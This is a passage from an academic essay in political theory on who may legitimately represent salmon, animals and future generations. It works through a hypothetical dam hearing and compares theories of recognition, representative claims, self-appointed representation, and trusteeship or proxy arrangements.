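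Rehfeld would reply to Campos that the officer does represent the salmon, in the same sense as the envoy represents his country, and that the missing authorization bears on whether the panel should have recognized her. Their dispute is partly about the word "representative". Both could agree that the panel's rule is a poor one, but Campos would conclude that the officer is only an advocate and Rehfeld that she is an illegitimate representative. Rehfeld's usage has the advantage of letting us describe what the chairman did before we judge it. Its drawback is that "representative" becomes a much less flattering title than most people who claim it would like.

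### Who has to accept the claim?

Fossen contrasts Rehfeld and Saward by what they set out to explain. Rehfeld wants to know why Edward Kennedy was the representative of Massachusetts in 1984 and Rehfeld's mother, Beverly, was not. Saward wants to know what people are doing when they claim that someone represents someone.

Suppose the landowners' agent tells the panel that he also speaks for the tenants, and the panel accepts this. For Rehfeld, if the panel's rules allow it, the agent represents the tenants whatever they think, though perhaps illegitimately. For Saward, the claim has succeeded with one audience, but it is legitimate only if the tenants themselves accept it, and they may well reject it.

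Rehfeld's theory still gives an answer for the salmon, since the panel can recognize a spokesperson whether or not the represented can. But that answer is about the panel, and the theory includes no rule that a panel ought to use for fish. Saward does say whose acceptance makes a claim legitimate, but the salmon, as the constituency, cannot give it. Someone who favors his test could conclude that no claim to speak for animals is ever legitimate, which amounts to the strict view. They could let other people accept on the salmon's behalf, but would then have to explain what entitles those people to do so. Or they could ask what the salmon would accept if salmon could judge, but salmon able to judge a claim might have little in common with the ones in the river.

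Saward could say that a claim to represent future people remains open until they judge it. That would fairly describe how later generations judge people who spoke up for them, but the panel has to decide by the end of the month, before future people can judge the claim.

### A convenient spokesperson

If acceptance by an audience is enough to make someone a representative, it matters what the audience wants. Suppose the government wants the dam and the chairman knows it. Two groups apply to speak for the salmon. One will oppose any dam on the river. The other receives a grant from the construction company and thinks a fish ladder would be enough. The chairman recognizes the second group and records its consent. Under Rehfeld's theory, the report is then correct to say that the salmon's representative was satisfied.

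A chairman with the same aim could also do the reverse and choose a spokesman so extravagant that nobody takes the salmon seriously again.

The panel does not suffer the consequences of choosing a compliant representative for the salmon, as voters do when they elect a compliant fool as their councillor. In Saward's own examples, the audience is often not the group being represented. The anti-globalization demonstrators in Genoa, for instance, presented themselves to Western governments as representatives of the oppressed.

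Rehfeld can agree that the chairman's rule is corrupt, and he might add that his theory helps explain why: the chairman was the wrong selection agent because he applied a rule in a matter where he had an interest. An independent court could have chosen instead. I think this reply succeeds as far as it goes, but the principle that a selection agent should be disinterested doesn't come from his theory, and we would believe it with or without a theory of recognition.

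Saward can answer that the rejected group will protest, and that protest is part of how representation works. Protest helps if somebody is listening. The group may go to the newspapers, as the Franklin River's defenders did, but the chairman still controls who is heard when the decision is made. A species with no human admirers has no rejected group to protest for it.

The problem is worse when a representative has more than one audience. Fossen describes Saward's later work on "shape-shifting representation", in which politicians present themselves differently in different settings. The officer has at least two audiences, the panel and the charity's donors. She might tell donors that the salmon need a river without any dam, then tell the panel, when it offers a fish ladder, that they could live with a dam that has one. Voters can compare what a politician has told different groups, but the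 salmon can't do this with the officer's claims, and each of her audiences has reason to like what it heard.

### Do claims create the interests they describe?

Tanasescu (2014), in *Rethinking representation*, builds on Saward's account but denies that representing animals or rivers means passing on interests they already have. He holds that the claim itself turns the animal or river into a political subject with interests, and mainly expresses how the speaker wants people to relate to it. If he is right, we can no longer suppose that the salmon already have interests, which the officer describes more or less accurately.

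Tanasescu's best example concerns sled dogs. Someone who raises them may say that a dog is best off tied to its doghouse when it isn't pulling. Someone else may find this preposterous and say the dog obviously wants to be free. Both can cite what they know about dogs. Tanasescu thinks no amount of evidence would settle the matter between reasonable people, because they disagree about how humans should live with dogs, and each has built their own answer into their description of the dog. He makes a similar point with a poem by Walter de la Mare that calls a titmouse "this tiny son of life". The phrase invites the reader to see the bird as a fellow creature, rather than reporting anything about its biology.

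Tanasescu adds that such claims are also about the people who make them. When campaigners in Ecuador lobbied the Constitutional Assembly to grant nature legal rights, they called nature our mother. He thinks they were also presenting themselves as people with a superior moral outlook, and setting themselves apart from those who saw nature differently or were not in a position to see it that way. Similarly, when the charity in the dam example says "The salmon ask you to spare this river", it seems to tell its audience more about itself than about salmon.

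This warning is useful but overstated. Evidence could settle much of the sled-dog dispute. If tied dogs pace until their paws bleed and loose ones sleep, the owner has learned something that doesn't depend on how anyone describes the dogs. If they all sleep soundly, the critic has learned something too. The two may still disagree about whether freedom matters to a dog that doesn't miss it. Similarly, salmon eggs under silt die from lack of oxygen, whatever anyone claims about them. Tanasescu says in a footnote that he does not deny that people can know things about other creatures, and elsewhere that knowledge supports a claim without settling it. On that milder reading, a claim makes the salmon a party to the hearing, whose side someone can take, but the salmon already needed clean gravel.

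Tanasescu thinks a claim has no prior interests to match, so he proposes that it should instead survive open dialogue, in which other people make rival claims in the same creature's name. He borrows the idea from Disch, who judges how democratic representation is by how far it draws out objections from the represented. In Tanasescu's extension, however, both the rival claimants and the audience are human, so a claim might survive because it suits everyone taking part, as the claim that cattle are here for our use did for a long time.

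### Describing the salmon and acting in their name

Fossen accepts much of what Saward says but thinks that he conflates two meanings of the verb "represent". One is acting for somebody, as a lawyer represents a client. The other is portraying something as something, as when the lawyer represents her client as an innocent bystander in her closing statement. The first relation has two terms, a representative and the person she represents. The second has three: a portrayal, its subject, and what it portrays the subject as.

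Saward's formula fits the first sentence well enough, but it has no clear place for "innocent bystander" in the second. The referent is the client, and if we call "innocent bystander" the object, we lose the fact that the statement is about this particular man. Fossen therefore adds another term, the characterization, and says that the object is the referent together with its characterization, the client *as* an innocent bystander. He draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who noticed that a painting of a frail old man may also be a painting of Churchill, so we may have to say two things to explain what the picture is of.

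This distinction lets us separate the parts of the officer's performance. Fossen's example is the spokesperson of a retirees' association who says that she speaks for the elderly, that they deserve their hard-earned pensions, and that the government should scrap its plan to raise the retirement age. An opponent can dispute any one of these claims without disputing the others. At the dam hearing, the officer claims a status when she says that she speaks for the salmon, portrays them when she says that they need to reach the upper gravel beds, and acts for them if she withdraws her objection in exchange for a fish ladder.

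The panel can therefore accept the officer's account of the fish without recognizing her as their representative. It can find that she is right about the gravel beds, attribute the point to her charity in its report, and otherwise treat her as an advocate. It could also recognize her as the fish's representative while doubting most of what she says about them, much as a court hears a defence lawyer whom it does not believe. An audience that thinks in terms of a single "representative claim" may not notice that it has these choices, as the chairman in the example did not.

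Saward could reply that nobody can act for others without portraying them. If the officer drops her objection in exchange for a fish ladder, she implies that salmon can use ladders. Fossen grants this. A lawyer who cross-examines a witness implicitly presents her client as having an interest in showing that the witness is unreliable. But someone can portray others without acting for them. A hydrologist who tells the panel what silt does to salmon eggs portrays the salmon but does not represent them as a lawyer represents a client. The distinction also helps answer the theorist Howard Schweber's complaint that writers such as Saward define representation so broadly that it covers nearly everything in politics. Fossen replies that portrayal is nearly everywhere, while acting for others is a particular role with limits, and that a theory of that role still has to specify those limits.

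Fossen bases his view of the representative's role on Pitkin's demand that a representative be responsive to the represented, which he takes to be a demand about reasons. The representative must justify what she does by the interests of those she represents, but they do not have to justify themselves by hers. This holds even if she helped to shape what they want. She must also accept that she may be wrong about their interests and leave them room to contest her view.

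The officer can meet the first demand. If the panel asks why she agreed to the ladder, she has to answer in terms of the fish, and "our members were keen to settle" is not enough. The second demand assumes, as Fossen says, that both sides are capable of judgment. She would be a better spokesperson if she admitted that she may be wrong about the salmon, published her data and answered every letter from the rival biologist. But the salmon still could not contest what she says, so she can be only partly responsive to them. She can do a little more for the people of the next century by leaving a record of her reasons for them to judge.

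## Authorization and accountability without elections

In 1999 and 2000, protesters in Seattle, Washington and Prague tried to shut down meetings of the World Trade Organization, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Student groups, unions and charities among them said they were acting for the world's poor. *The Economist* asked of one of the best-known charities, "Who elected Oxfam?" It assumed that nobody had and that this settled the matter. It complained that such groups were "unelected, unaccountable and very often unrepresentative". Yet they stopped the trade talks in Seattle, and firms and governments brought Oxfam in to help design debt relief.

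In *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2017), the political theorist Laura Montanaro holds, like Rehfeld, that someone represents a group when the relevant decision-makers accept her as the group's representative. No African voters elected the musician Bono, but he went to the leaders of the G8, a group of large economies, as a spokesman for Africans burdened by debt and disease, and they received him as one. Montanaro argues that self-appointed representatives can also be democratic if they give political presence to the people a decision affects and if those people can authorize them and hold them to account by means other than voting.

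In Montanaro's sense, people are politically present when they are perceptible and relevant to a body whose decision could help or harm them. If a panel deciding on a dam has never thought about who will live downstream in a hundred years, a charity's officer who raises the problem of silt makes those people present. Montanaro's 2010 thesis, *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, traces the value of presence to the affected-interests principle. Self-appointed speakers can reach people whom electoral districts leave out, such as farmers across the border from the dam. But presence can also do harm, since a panel with a false picture of a group may treat it worse than a panel with no picture of it.

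### Those she speaks for and those who can stop her

Montanaro distinguishes a speaker's claimed constituency, the group she says she represents, from her authorizing constituency, the group with the power to approve her and demand an account from her. In an ordinary election, a councillor's voters are both. Bono's claimed constituency is Africans suffering from poverty and disease, but he seeks authorization from ONE, the campaigning organisation he co-founded, which claimed more than seven million members in 2016. If few of those members belong to the group he speaks for, Montanaro thinks we can fairly ask whether the arrangement is paternalistic.

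Bono could point to his results, since he helped bring about the G8's promise to double its funding to fight poverty and disease in Africa. Montanaro gives such results some weight. She wants us to judge self-appointed representatives by who controls them and by their effects, including those on third parties, because successful advocacy for one group can hurt another.

The case of the tenants on the flood plain below the dam shows how control can work without elections. A self-appointed spokesman might be subject to five kinds of such control.

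- Membership. Households join his association, question him at its meetings and can refuse to renew.
- Donations. They pay for his work, and he has to stop or change course if the money dries up.
- Public endorsement. They sign his letter to the panel or stand behind him at the hearing, which shows the panel that he has their backing. They can also take their names off the letter.
- Protest. They tell the panel or the newspapers that he has got them wrong.
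- Leaving. They go over to a rival, and he can no longer plausibly say that he speaks for forty households.

The first three work mainly as authorization, while protest and leaving work mainly as penalties. Montanaro points out that self-appointed representatives lack the coercive powers of legislators and work mostly by publicity, advocacy and persuasion. These penalties hurt because a spokesman whose own side contradicts him in public loses most of his ability to persuade.

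All five are rougher than a ballot. A tenant who gives fifty pounds a month has more influence than one who gives five, and some may sign a letter because a neighbour is watching. But Montanaro notes that elections are clumsy too. A voter has one vote to respond to a party's whole platform, while a tenant who speaks at the hearing can say that she wants a flood wall rather than compensation.

Self-appointed representatives fall into four types, depending on whether they make the people affected politically present and whether those people can authorize them and hold them to account.

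| Type | Are the people affected politically present? | Who can authorize the speaker and call her to account? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Yes | The people affected | The National Organization for Women, speaking for its own members |
| Surrogate | Yes | Others, or nobody | Bono on African debt |
| Skewed | No, or barely | Her own supporters, who have less at stake | A group that speaks for people whom politics already serves well |
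| Failed | No, or in a false light | Nobody among them | The protest groups, if *The Economist* was right that their demands would cost poor workers their factories |

Placing a real speaker in the table takes judgment, and the answer can depend on whom she is speaking for. When the National Organization for Women claims to speak for all women, including those who never joined, its position looks more like Bono's. Martin Luther King's congregation and other activists encouraged him, but he spoke for many more people than them. Those people could join his marches or stay at home, and they could also listen to Malcolm X, who spoke for the same people with a very different message. No one elected King, but his position seems much closer to democratic representation than Bono's.

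### The same controls in the hands of salmon and the unborn

For the salmon and the people of the next century, someone else holds every one of these controls.

The charity's members can question, outvote and replace the officer, but salmon cannot join. A person born in the valley in ninety years' time could join if the charity still exists, and might even get it to apologize for what it told the panel, but by then it would be too late to hold the officer to account or change the decision.

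Donations give control to people with money, and the charity's donors have a good deal of influence over what the officer says. They are also less able than the tenants to check what they are told. A tenant can compare her spokesman's account of flooding with the state of her own kitchen floor, but a donor in a distant city knows about the salmon mostly from the charity's newsletter, which the officer writes. The people best placed to penalize the officer therefore rely on her for the facts by which they would judge her.

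The salmon cannot endorse the woman who speaks for them. If they return to a gravel bed that the charity has cleaned, that is evidence only about the gravel. People not yet born can approve of her only later, and the prospect of a good reputation in a hundred years motivates some people but not others. A two-year-old in the valley has a better chance of holding her to account, because in twenty years, while she is still working, he may be able to say whether she spoke well for him.

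Animals and future generations cannot object to the claims people make about them. Campaigners may call a mass of dead fish on a riverbank a protest, but somebody has to collect the fish, work out what killed them and then object. The unborn don't provide even that kind of evidence, since there are no bodies to examine. Anyone who protests on their behalf is another self-appointed representative.

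When unhappy members leave an association, its spokesman is weakened. Salmon can also leave a river, in the sense that fewer return each autumn, but their decline may strengthen the officer who speaks for them, because an appeal for a fish close to vanishing may well raise more money than an appeal for one that is doing fine. This matters even if she isn't cynical. She faces no automatic penalty for the salmon's worst outcome unless someone decides in advance that she should.

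Montanaro allows for constituencies in this position when she writes that a claimed constituency may benefit from representation even if it "does not, perhaps cannot, exercise authorization". But "does not" and "cannot" cover different cases. Bono could recruit Africans into ONE and give them seats on its board, so calling him a surrogate points to a reform he could make. The officer can make no such reform. However conscientious she is, and even with her donors' approval, she can do no better than the surrogate cell of the table.

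### What a surrogate may claim

Surrogate status still matters. If nobody else would have told the panel about the gravel beds, the officer has put neglected interests before people who can protect them, and the panel is better placed to decide. She can then pass Montanaro's test of effects, which depends on whether the salmon did better because she spoke and on what the farmers who wanted the water lost as a result. The test is harder to apply to the people of the next century, because the dam will affect which people are born.

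Montanaro says that a representative whose donors stand in for the represented may do them good, "but not in a manner that is recognizably democratic". She adds that we should be especially cautious about the effects where the represented have no power to approve or disapprove. A panel can treat the tenants' silence as some evidence that their spokesman is doing a fair job, but the salmon's silence is no evidence either way, so the panel has to examine the condition of the river.

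It also does not seem to give her authority to close a deal. Montanaro adjusts her standards to the powers that self-appointed representatives usually have, which are to publicize and persuade. That is why signatures on a letter can authorize a spokesman, while a legislator needs a ballot. If the panel gives the officer a vote, or treats her consent to a fish ladder as the salmon's consent, she is doing more than persuading, and the reason for accepting lighter controls no longer applies. A speaker who has no one to authorize her might therefore have a decent claim to be heard but only a weak claim to a veto.

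### Answerable to the wrong people

Tighter control by outsiders may make representation of the voiceless worse. Montanaro's theory could suggest the opposite, that because some control is better than none, a charity with active donors must be more legitimate than a lone campaigner with a private income. But suppose the officer believes that a hatchery would ruin the wild run, while her largest donors like to see a river full of fish and threaten to stop giving unless she supports one. If she gives way, she fails the salmon because she has been perfectly accountable to her authorizing constituency, whereas the lone campaigner would have told the panel the truth.

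Montanaro sees the danger. She writes that a self-appointed representative's duties might skew toward those who authorize her with their donations and away from those she claims to represent. Her answer is that this is precisely why we should insist on calling such people representatives. If we thought of Oxfam as an organisation like any other, it would owe an account mainly to its members and its board. Once we call it a representative of the poor, we can say that it has let the poor down even when its donors are delighted. (The theorist Jennifer Rubenstein draws the opposite lesson and would judge such organisations by how they use their power, without asking whether they represent anyone.)

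This answer gives critics the right terms for a complaint, but it gives no one the means to enforce it. Some of the poor can complain for themselves when Oxfam fails them, but if the officer fails the salmon, only other people can complain, and the donors who pushed her into supporting the hatchery are unlikely to do so.

A better reply is that the person to whom a duty is owed is often not the person who enforces it. A small child cannot sack a negligent guardian, but a court can, and the guardian's duties are still owed to the child. On this view it doesn't matter that outsiders hold the power to enforce, provided they use it for the salmon. Some donors probably do, since they gain nothing from the river except knowing that the fish are there. Montanaro herself considers the possibility that donors act as a "sympathetic proxy" for the people a speaker claims to represent.

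The reply works for the judge because he has no stake in the child's money, can call witnesses and has to apply a standard that other people wrote. Donors, by contrast, have their own preferences about rivers, learn most of what they know from the officer, and may withdraw their money for any reason. Their control is still useful because it can catch an officer who spends the money on herself, and it is evidence that she is honest with the people who pay her. But it counts as accountability in the sense that matters here only if they use it on the salmon's behalf, and the hatchery case shows that they may want something else. For this reason, some governments have given the task to public offices, which brings other difficulties.

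### Whose approval counts in practice

Political scientists have only recently begun to trace what happens to such claims after someone makes them. In *Claims of Representation* (2021), Guasti and Geissel followed claims through three experiments in local democracy in Germany. They asked whether the claimed constituency accepted each claim and whether the deciding authority did. They call both kinds of acceptance authorization, though "recognition" would be a better word for the authority's acceptance.

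One of their examples is an advocacy group that claims to represent "justice for farm animals". The animals cannot accept this claim, but a ministry of agriculture can, and it can invite the group to submit proposals on the animals' well-being. Only the ministry's kind of acceptance is therefore possible, and the ministry also has farmers to consider.

The Frankfurt case suggests what happens when a representative's standing depends mostly on the authority's acceptance. Residents without a German passport elect a Council for Foreigners there, so its members are not self-appointed, but their authorization is weak because turnout was only 7.9% in 1997 and fell to 6.2% in 2015. Guasti and Geissel examined 284 of the council's claims from 2006 to 2017 and found that the city accepted 10% of its proposals and rejected 31%. They class the rest as "processed". Most of the accepted proposals, such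 as multilingual staff in the office for older residents, fitted the city's existing aim of an open and inclusive society. Most of the rejected ones, such as separate hours for Muslim women at the public pools, went against city policy. Guasti and Geissel think the council had drifted from representing foreigners to representing conservative Muslims, whatever their citizenship, and that the city was right to be wary.

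They may well be right about the council. But to reject those proposals, the city needed to know only its own policies, not what foreigners wanted. We can't infer from a low turnout and a hostile city hall whether foreign women in Frankfurt would have liked the swimming hours, though a survey might have shown this. A city that judges claims by whether they fit its own aims would turn away a good spokesman with unwelcome news as readily as a bad one. The chairman did the same when he picked a compliant voice for the salmon.

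In Münster, residents could submit proposals for the city budget and rate one another's online. Of 20 proposals that Guasti and Geissel drew at random from the 2016 round, 16 appealed to a general value, mainly the common good, and four to a particular group such as cyclists. Participants voted eight onto their list of the best, and the council also accepted eight, but the two sets only partly overlapped. Three of the accepted proposals led to action. The council asked whether each idea would work and whether the city could carry it out, and did not treat the proposers as anybody's representatives. Strict theorists would like the dam panel to ask much the same questions about the fish ladder.

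The Hamburg case is the most relevant to people who cannot speak for themselves. The city-state debated a school reform between 2008 and 2010, and Guasti and Geissel coded 70 claims from that debate. More than half concerned particular people, chiefly children, pupils and parents. Only 19% were outright claims to represent somebody. The most common kind, at 43%, were accusations that someone else failed to represent people, as when a critic said that the government did not represent the interests of pupils. Supporters made 79% of the claims, and every party in the state parliament eventually backed the reform, but a citizens' initiative called "We want to learn" forced a referendum and defeated it.

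The initiative's name presents its demand as the pupils' own, but most pupils were too young to vote in the referendum. Adults, some of them with children at the schools, chose between rival accounts of what was good for children. Afterwards the Christian Democrats, who had governed the city during the reform and then renounced it, gave the initiative's leader fifth place on their list for the next election. The party and voters rewarded him, and might have done so whether or not the children were better off, though the pupils would at least be old enough within a few years to give their own view of the result.

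## Authority from knowledge, care or shared interests

The charity's officer can show that she has studied the river for years and cares what happens to it, though she cannot show that the salmon approve of her. Several theorists think that knowledge, care and similar qualities give a person some right to speak for others. They disagree about which quality matters and how large a role it justifies.

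### An expert who cares

O'Neill holds that when authorization, accountability and presence are all missing, a claim to speak for nonhumans or future generations rests on the speaker's knowledge and care. Teaching notes from Lancaster University add that arguments about whose knowledge counts are partly arguments about who may represent others. Ecologists who say they speak on behalf of nature cite their knowledge as their credential. So if the dam panel treats a biologist's doctorate as proof that she knows the salmon, and a fisher's thirty years on the river as anecdote, it has already partly decided who speaks for the salmon.

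Care matters as well as knowledge because companies can hire experts. The construction company's biologist may know as much about salmon as the officer does. But the salmon have no say in whether the officer cares about them, just as they had no say in her appointment. O'Neill still wants a clearer account of how other people may contest what small deliberative bodies decide.

Vink (2019), in *The open society and its animals*, takes a minimum standard of knowledge from the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, who require only that a representative's judgments about the interests at stake be "better than random". Anyone who has learned that silt smothers salmon eggs can meet that standard. Vink asks for more, because an animal's representative must sometimes overrule the animal. In her example, a lethal canine disease breaks out in a national park and the authorities close the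 park to dogs, but the local dogs still pull their owners towards the gate. A representative who treated this as an instruction would campaign to lift the ban, and some of the dogs would die. A politician can respect a sunbed user's choice to risk skin cancer because the user generally understands the risk, but the dogs know nothing about the disease. Vink therefore wants the representative to work out the animals' interests from science, experience and reason, and to put those interests before the animals' expressed preferences.

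She finds a model for this in Burke's trustee, a role Burke took on himself. In 1778 he voted against the explicit wishes of his Bristol constituents on trade with Ireland, and by 1780 he was so unpopular there that he had no chance of re-election. His case shows that a trustee can defy the people he represents, but also that the people of Bristol could tell him he was wrong and remove him.

The political theorist Robyn Eckersley rejects the trustee model for a different reason. She imagines speaking for orange-bellied parrots whose habitat a development would destroy. She is not their delegate, because they gave her no mandate. She cannot rely on expertise or likeness, because she is not an ornithologist and does not resemble the parrots. She is not a trustee in Burke's sense either, because he supposed that a trustee and his constituents shared interests and sympathies that ran in both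 directions. Hers run only one way, and she can truthfully say only that she cares what happens to the parrots. She concludes that her job is "nature advocacy", which means persuading other people to care about parrots and other species, and to support measures that protect them, by putting the case in the best possible light as a lawyer would.

Vink can answer that a trustee doesn't need reciprocity. Feinberg's examples of infants with trustees show this, whatever Burke believed. That seems a good reply about the meaning of "trustee", but it doesn't fully answer Eckersley's worry. Shared interests gave Bristol some reason to trust Burke's judgment, since his decisions would affect him too. The officer may live in a city a hundred miles away and be unaffected by whether the panel approves the dam.

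Eckersley's comparison with a lawyer has its own difficulty. A lawyer can put her client's case in the best light because somebody else will argue the other side and a judge will decide. If the officer is the only person at the hearing who knows anything about fish, the panel needs her to be candid about the weak points in her case.

### Making the salmon's interests one's own

Goodin would have the whole electorate speak for nature. In his 1996 article, as Saward reports it, he argues that natural objects have objective values, that some of these values can properly count as interests, and that such interests deserve political representation like any others. Because the bearers of these interests cannot speak, people who can speak should include those interests in their own. Goodin calls such interests "encapsulated".

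Suppose a few thousand voters in the valley come to care about the salmon much as they care about their water bills. A councillor who defends the river then does what his constituents want. Nobody has to authorize a spokesperson for the fish, because the voters now hold the salmon's interest as their own and can complain to him or vote him out. This proposal deals with authorization more neatly than any other in this family.

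The drawback is that the salmon count only as far as voters care about them, and voters facing a hard winter may care less about fish and more about cheap power. Goodin himself sees no guarantee that people will take in nature's interests completely or represent them perfectly. Voters may also understand those interests differently. One may think of the salmon as a wild creature that must reach the upper gravel beds, and another as a fish that ought to be plentiful and good to eat. Both have made the salmon's interests their own, as they understand them, but they will disagree about the hatchery.

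### Electing people who care

Andrew Dobson proposed in 1996 that a legislature reserve some seats for representatives of future generations, who could propose laws and vote on them like any other member. Ekeli (2016) describes the proposal in detail in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*. Only environmentalists and their organisations, which Dobson calls the environmental sustainability lobby, could stand for these seats or vote to fill them, acting as a proxy electorate for people who do not exist yet. Dobson also wants proxies for animals and, according to Saward, would let those proxies debate which animals to represent and to what extent.

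Ekeli traces the proxy electorate's legitimacy to its presumed care for posterity and its knowledge of environmental issues. Dobson therefore looks for the same qualities as O'Neill, but in the voters as well as the speaker. A representative who neglected the future would lose her seat, because the voters who could remove her would object. This arrangement is stronger than the charity's, where a donor who loses interest stops giving.

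Members of the lobby would have two votes and everyone else one. Dobson replies that they might give up their ordinary vote, since a vote for future generations is largely, though he admits not wholly, a vote for the present politics they would have chosen anyway. A nurse who belonged to a river charity, for example, would lose her direct say over who runs the hospitals.

Ekeli thinks this reply might work, but he sees a harder objection to Dobson's scheme, which is that it decides who speaks for posterity before any public debate about it. Environmentalists are not the only people who care about later generations, and belonging to a river charity gives no special insight into pension plans or budget deficits, which also matter to people not yet born. Environmentalists also disagree among themselves. At the dam hearing, a climate group might want the electricity because it replaces coal,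 while a river group might want the river to run freely. Ekeli would rather let any third of the legislators delay a bill until after an election, or demand a referendum on it, if they can make a plausible case that it would seriously harm posterity. His scheme does not require anyone to decide in advance who really cares about future people.

### Trustees of the right to decide

Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, thinks that schemes like Dobson's are wrong to make representatives of the future resemble ordinary ones. These schemes give up equal votes to get some accountability, and the representatives still have no constituents in the normal sense. He proposes that present generations act as trustees for future citizens, responsible only for the democratic process and not for everything those citizens will need.

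Thompson argues that present citizens should protect future citizens' capacity for collective decisions, because nobody can be confident what future citizens will want. People in the distant future may not want national parks or need renewable fuels, but whatever they want, they will need some way of deciding about it together. The less demanding version of his principle requires present citizens to leave future citizens at least as much of this capacity as present citizens have. He adapts this from John Locke, who allowed people to appropriate land if they left "enough, and as good" for others. The more demanding version requires present citizens to give future citizens as much control as they can without reducing their own.

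At the dam hearing, a trustee of this kind would take no position on clean water. She would object if the licence barred future councils from removing the dam for ninety-nine years, or bound the valley to buy the company's power for a century. She could object without knowing who will be alive in a hundred years or what they will want. If the dam goes ahead, Mara and her neighbours will live with those terms, and the objection still applies even though they owe their existence to the dam. Thompson considers it an advantage that his principle avoids the non-identity problem by not referring to specific individuals.

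The limits of the trustee's role are less clear. Suppose the dam would wipe out the salmon run, so that later citizens could never decide to keep it. If every irreversible loss reduces their control, the trustee must take a view on fish, forests and most other things, which requires all the knowledge Thompson hoped to spare her. If only rules about voting and government count, she cannot object to the extinction. On either reading, she does not act for the salmon's own sake. Thompson leans towards the narrow reading when he tentatively suggests that his trustees might challenge only political procedures.

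Thompson concedes that his trustees would lack accountability to future citizens. He hopes that a well-designed role can partly make up for this, citing research that roles can change the attitudes of the people who occupy them. His model is the Roman tribunes of the plebs, whose only mission was to protect the common people and who answered to nobody else while in office. As he notes, though, the plebs already existed, unlike future citizens, and they elected the tribunes. A modern version could be a commission of experts, but Thompson worries that experts would be both unaccountable and unlike the people they represent. Members of a citizens' assembly would at least be ordinary people. He points to British Columbia, where citizens chosen more or less at random met for nine months to consider a new electoral system and by all accounts rose above parochial concerns. This is encouraging evidence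 about how people think of their own province's long-term good, but it doesn't show whether they would do as well for people they will never meet.

### The speaker whom future people would accept

Byskov and Hyams, in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, start from Saward's test of whether the constituency accepts its representative, which future generations cannot yet apply. For such cases they propose a weaker test, the hypothetical acceptance criterion. Under this criterion, a legitimate representative of future generations must be willing and able to represent their interests in a way that we can reasonably expect they would approve of if they could.

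They argue that this is better than having no criterion, and that medicine already works in a similar way. When a patient cannot consent to treatment, a close relative may consent for him, but she must base her decision on what he would have agreed to.

A relative who speaks for a patient has usually known him for years, and may remember what he said when his own father was dying. Nobody has such memories of the next century's population, which weakens the analogy between speaking for a patient and speaking for future people. When a patient has never been able to form a view, as with a newborn baby, parents and doctors ordinarily ask what would be good for the patient.

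Byskov and Hyams anticipate a similar objection. They quote the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who objected to John Rawls that hypothetical agreement adds nothing to the argument that a proposal is fair and sensible. They don't take a side, but say that if Dworkin is right, their criterion amounts to requiring representatives to aim to consider future people's interests fairly. Many people already think politicians owe a similar duty to children, who also did not choose them.

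They also see that nobody could use the bare criterion at a hearing, because every candidate would say that future generations would approve of her, and it would be very hard to decide between the candidates. They therefore derive two narrower criteria.

For decisions about climate policy, the epistemic criterion requires a representative to have lived, to a reasonable degree, with the harmful effects of climate change or with the hazards it will probably make worse. Advisers can explain the science to her, but they can't so easily give her the knowledge that comes from having her home flooded. Byskov and Hyams similarly think that men alone cannot properly represent women.

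The motivational criterion requires representatives to be motivated enough to represent fairly the preferences, needs, values and interests that we can reasonably expect future generations to have. Motives are hard to verify, and anyone who wants the status of the office has a reason to fake them, so Byskov and Hyams look for a sign that is harder to fake. They cite the psychologist Daniel Batson's hypothesis that empathy for people produces an altruistic motive to help them, and studies in which people who had been through a similar experience often felt empathy. If both hold here, people who have suffered from climate change are likely to meet the motivational criterion because they meet the first. Byskov and Hyams conclude that communities already harmed by climate change are the best representatives of future generations in climate planning. They propose new public offices, with a selection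 process that favours members of these communities.

The argument depends heavily on its psychological step, but the evidence for that step is indirect. Two of the cited studies examined how similar experience affects empathy with a rape victim, who is a particular person with a particular history. Someone whose house flooded last year may feel strongly for a neighbour whose house also flooded, and much less for a stranger in the next century.

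Byskov and Hyams consider a related objection, that people who are suffering now may prefer quick relief, such as flood defences built with borrowed money that later generations have to repay. They reply that policies which help present victims will often help future ones as well. Reducing economic inequality, for instance, makes people less vulnerable to the climate, and the benefit can last. They add that empathy will restrain present victims in the remaining cases. The first reply is plausible, but future people most need their own spokesperson when their interests conflict with those of present victims, and in those cases only the argument from empathy applies.

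### The officer and the fisher

By these criteria, the charity's officer is a less obvious choice to speak for the people of the next century. She knows the river, but she may never have lived below an old dam. A better candidate might be a woman from another valley where the dam silted up after eighty years. She now pays a levy for its removal and could tell the panel what that is like.

But she resembles the valley's future residents only if the panel approves the dam. If the panel rejects it, they will live beside an undammed river, and the valley's current residents are the ones who know what that is like. Climate planners have less of this problem, since some warming will come whatever they decide. The dam panel would do best to hear from people in both places.

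Byskov and Hyams do not extend their test to animals, but their emphasis on a shared predicament suggests a candidate. Suppose a commercial fisher works at the mouth of the river and depends on the salmon for his living. Unlike Eckersley with the parrots, he would be harmed by harm to the animals, because his business would collapse if the run did. The panel can easily verify his motivation by looking at his accounts. He will probably argue as hard for the salmon as anyone could on silt, warm water and access to the gravel beds.

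The fisherman also makes his living by killing salmon, so he is a poor spokesman on how many fish people should catch. His stake is in the size of the run, not in how any one salmon fares, and he might welcome a hatchery that kept his nets full while the wild run died out. The company could also offer him more money than he would earn in twenty years of fishing. If he accepted, he would know as much about salmon as before but would no longer need them for his income.

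A shared interest therefore seems to give authority only on the matters where it is shared, and only for as long as it lasts. Burke's doctrine of virtual representation has the same limit. Bristol's members of Parliament could perhaps speak for Birmingham on trade in general, but hardly on a tax that Birmingham would pay to benefit Bristol's docks. Byskov and Hyams say that, as far as legitimacy goes, their argument favours choosing different representatives for different issues, which is a reason to work within this limit. The panel could listen to the fisher on spawning beds and ignore him on quotas. Someone else would have to notice where his interests differ from the salmon's, since he has good reason not to mention it.

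Byskov and Hyams also argue that a representative whom future people would accept need not be acceptable to the living as well. Critics might object that such a representative will be unfair to the living, but Byskov and Hyams think institutions should balance the generations through how much power they give each side's representatives. By the same reasoning, the officer need not make the case for cheap electricity, because the company's lawyer will. This does not excuse the fisher, because his bias on quotas favours himself.

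### Judged by the living

The panel, not future people, applies the hypothetical acceptance criterion. A chairman who wants the dam can sincerely expect later generations to approve of a speaker who promises them cheap electricity. Used alone, the criterion constrains him hardly more than asking whether he thinks the speaker is a good one.

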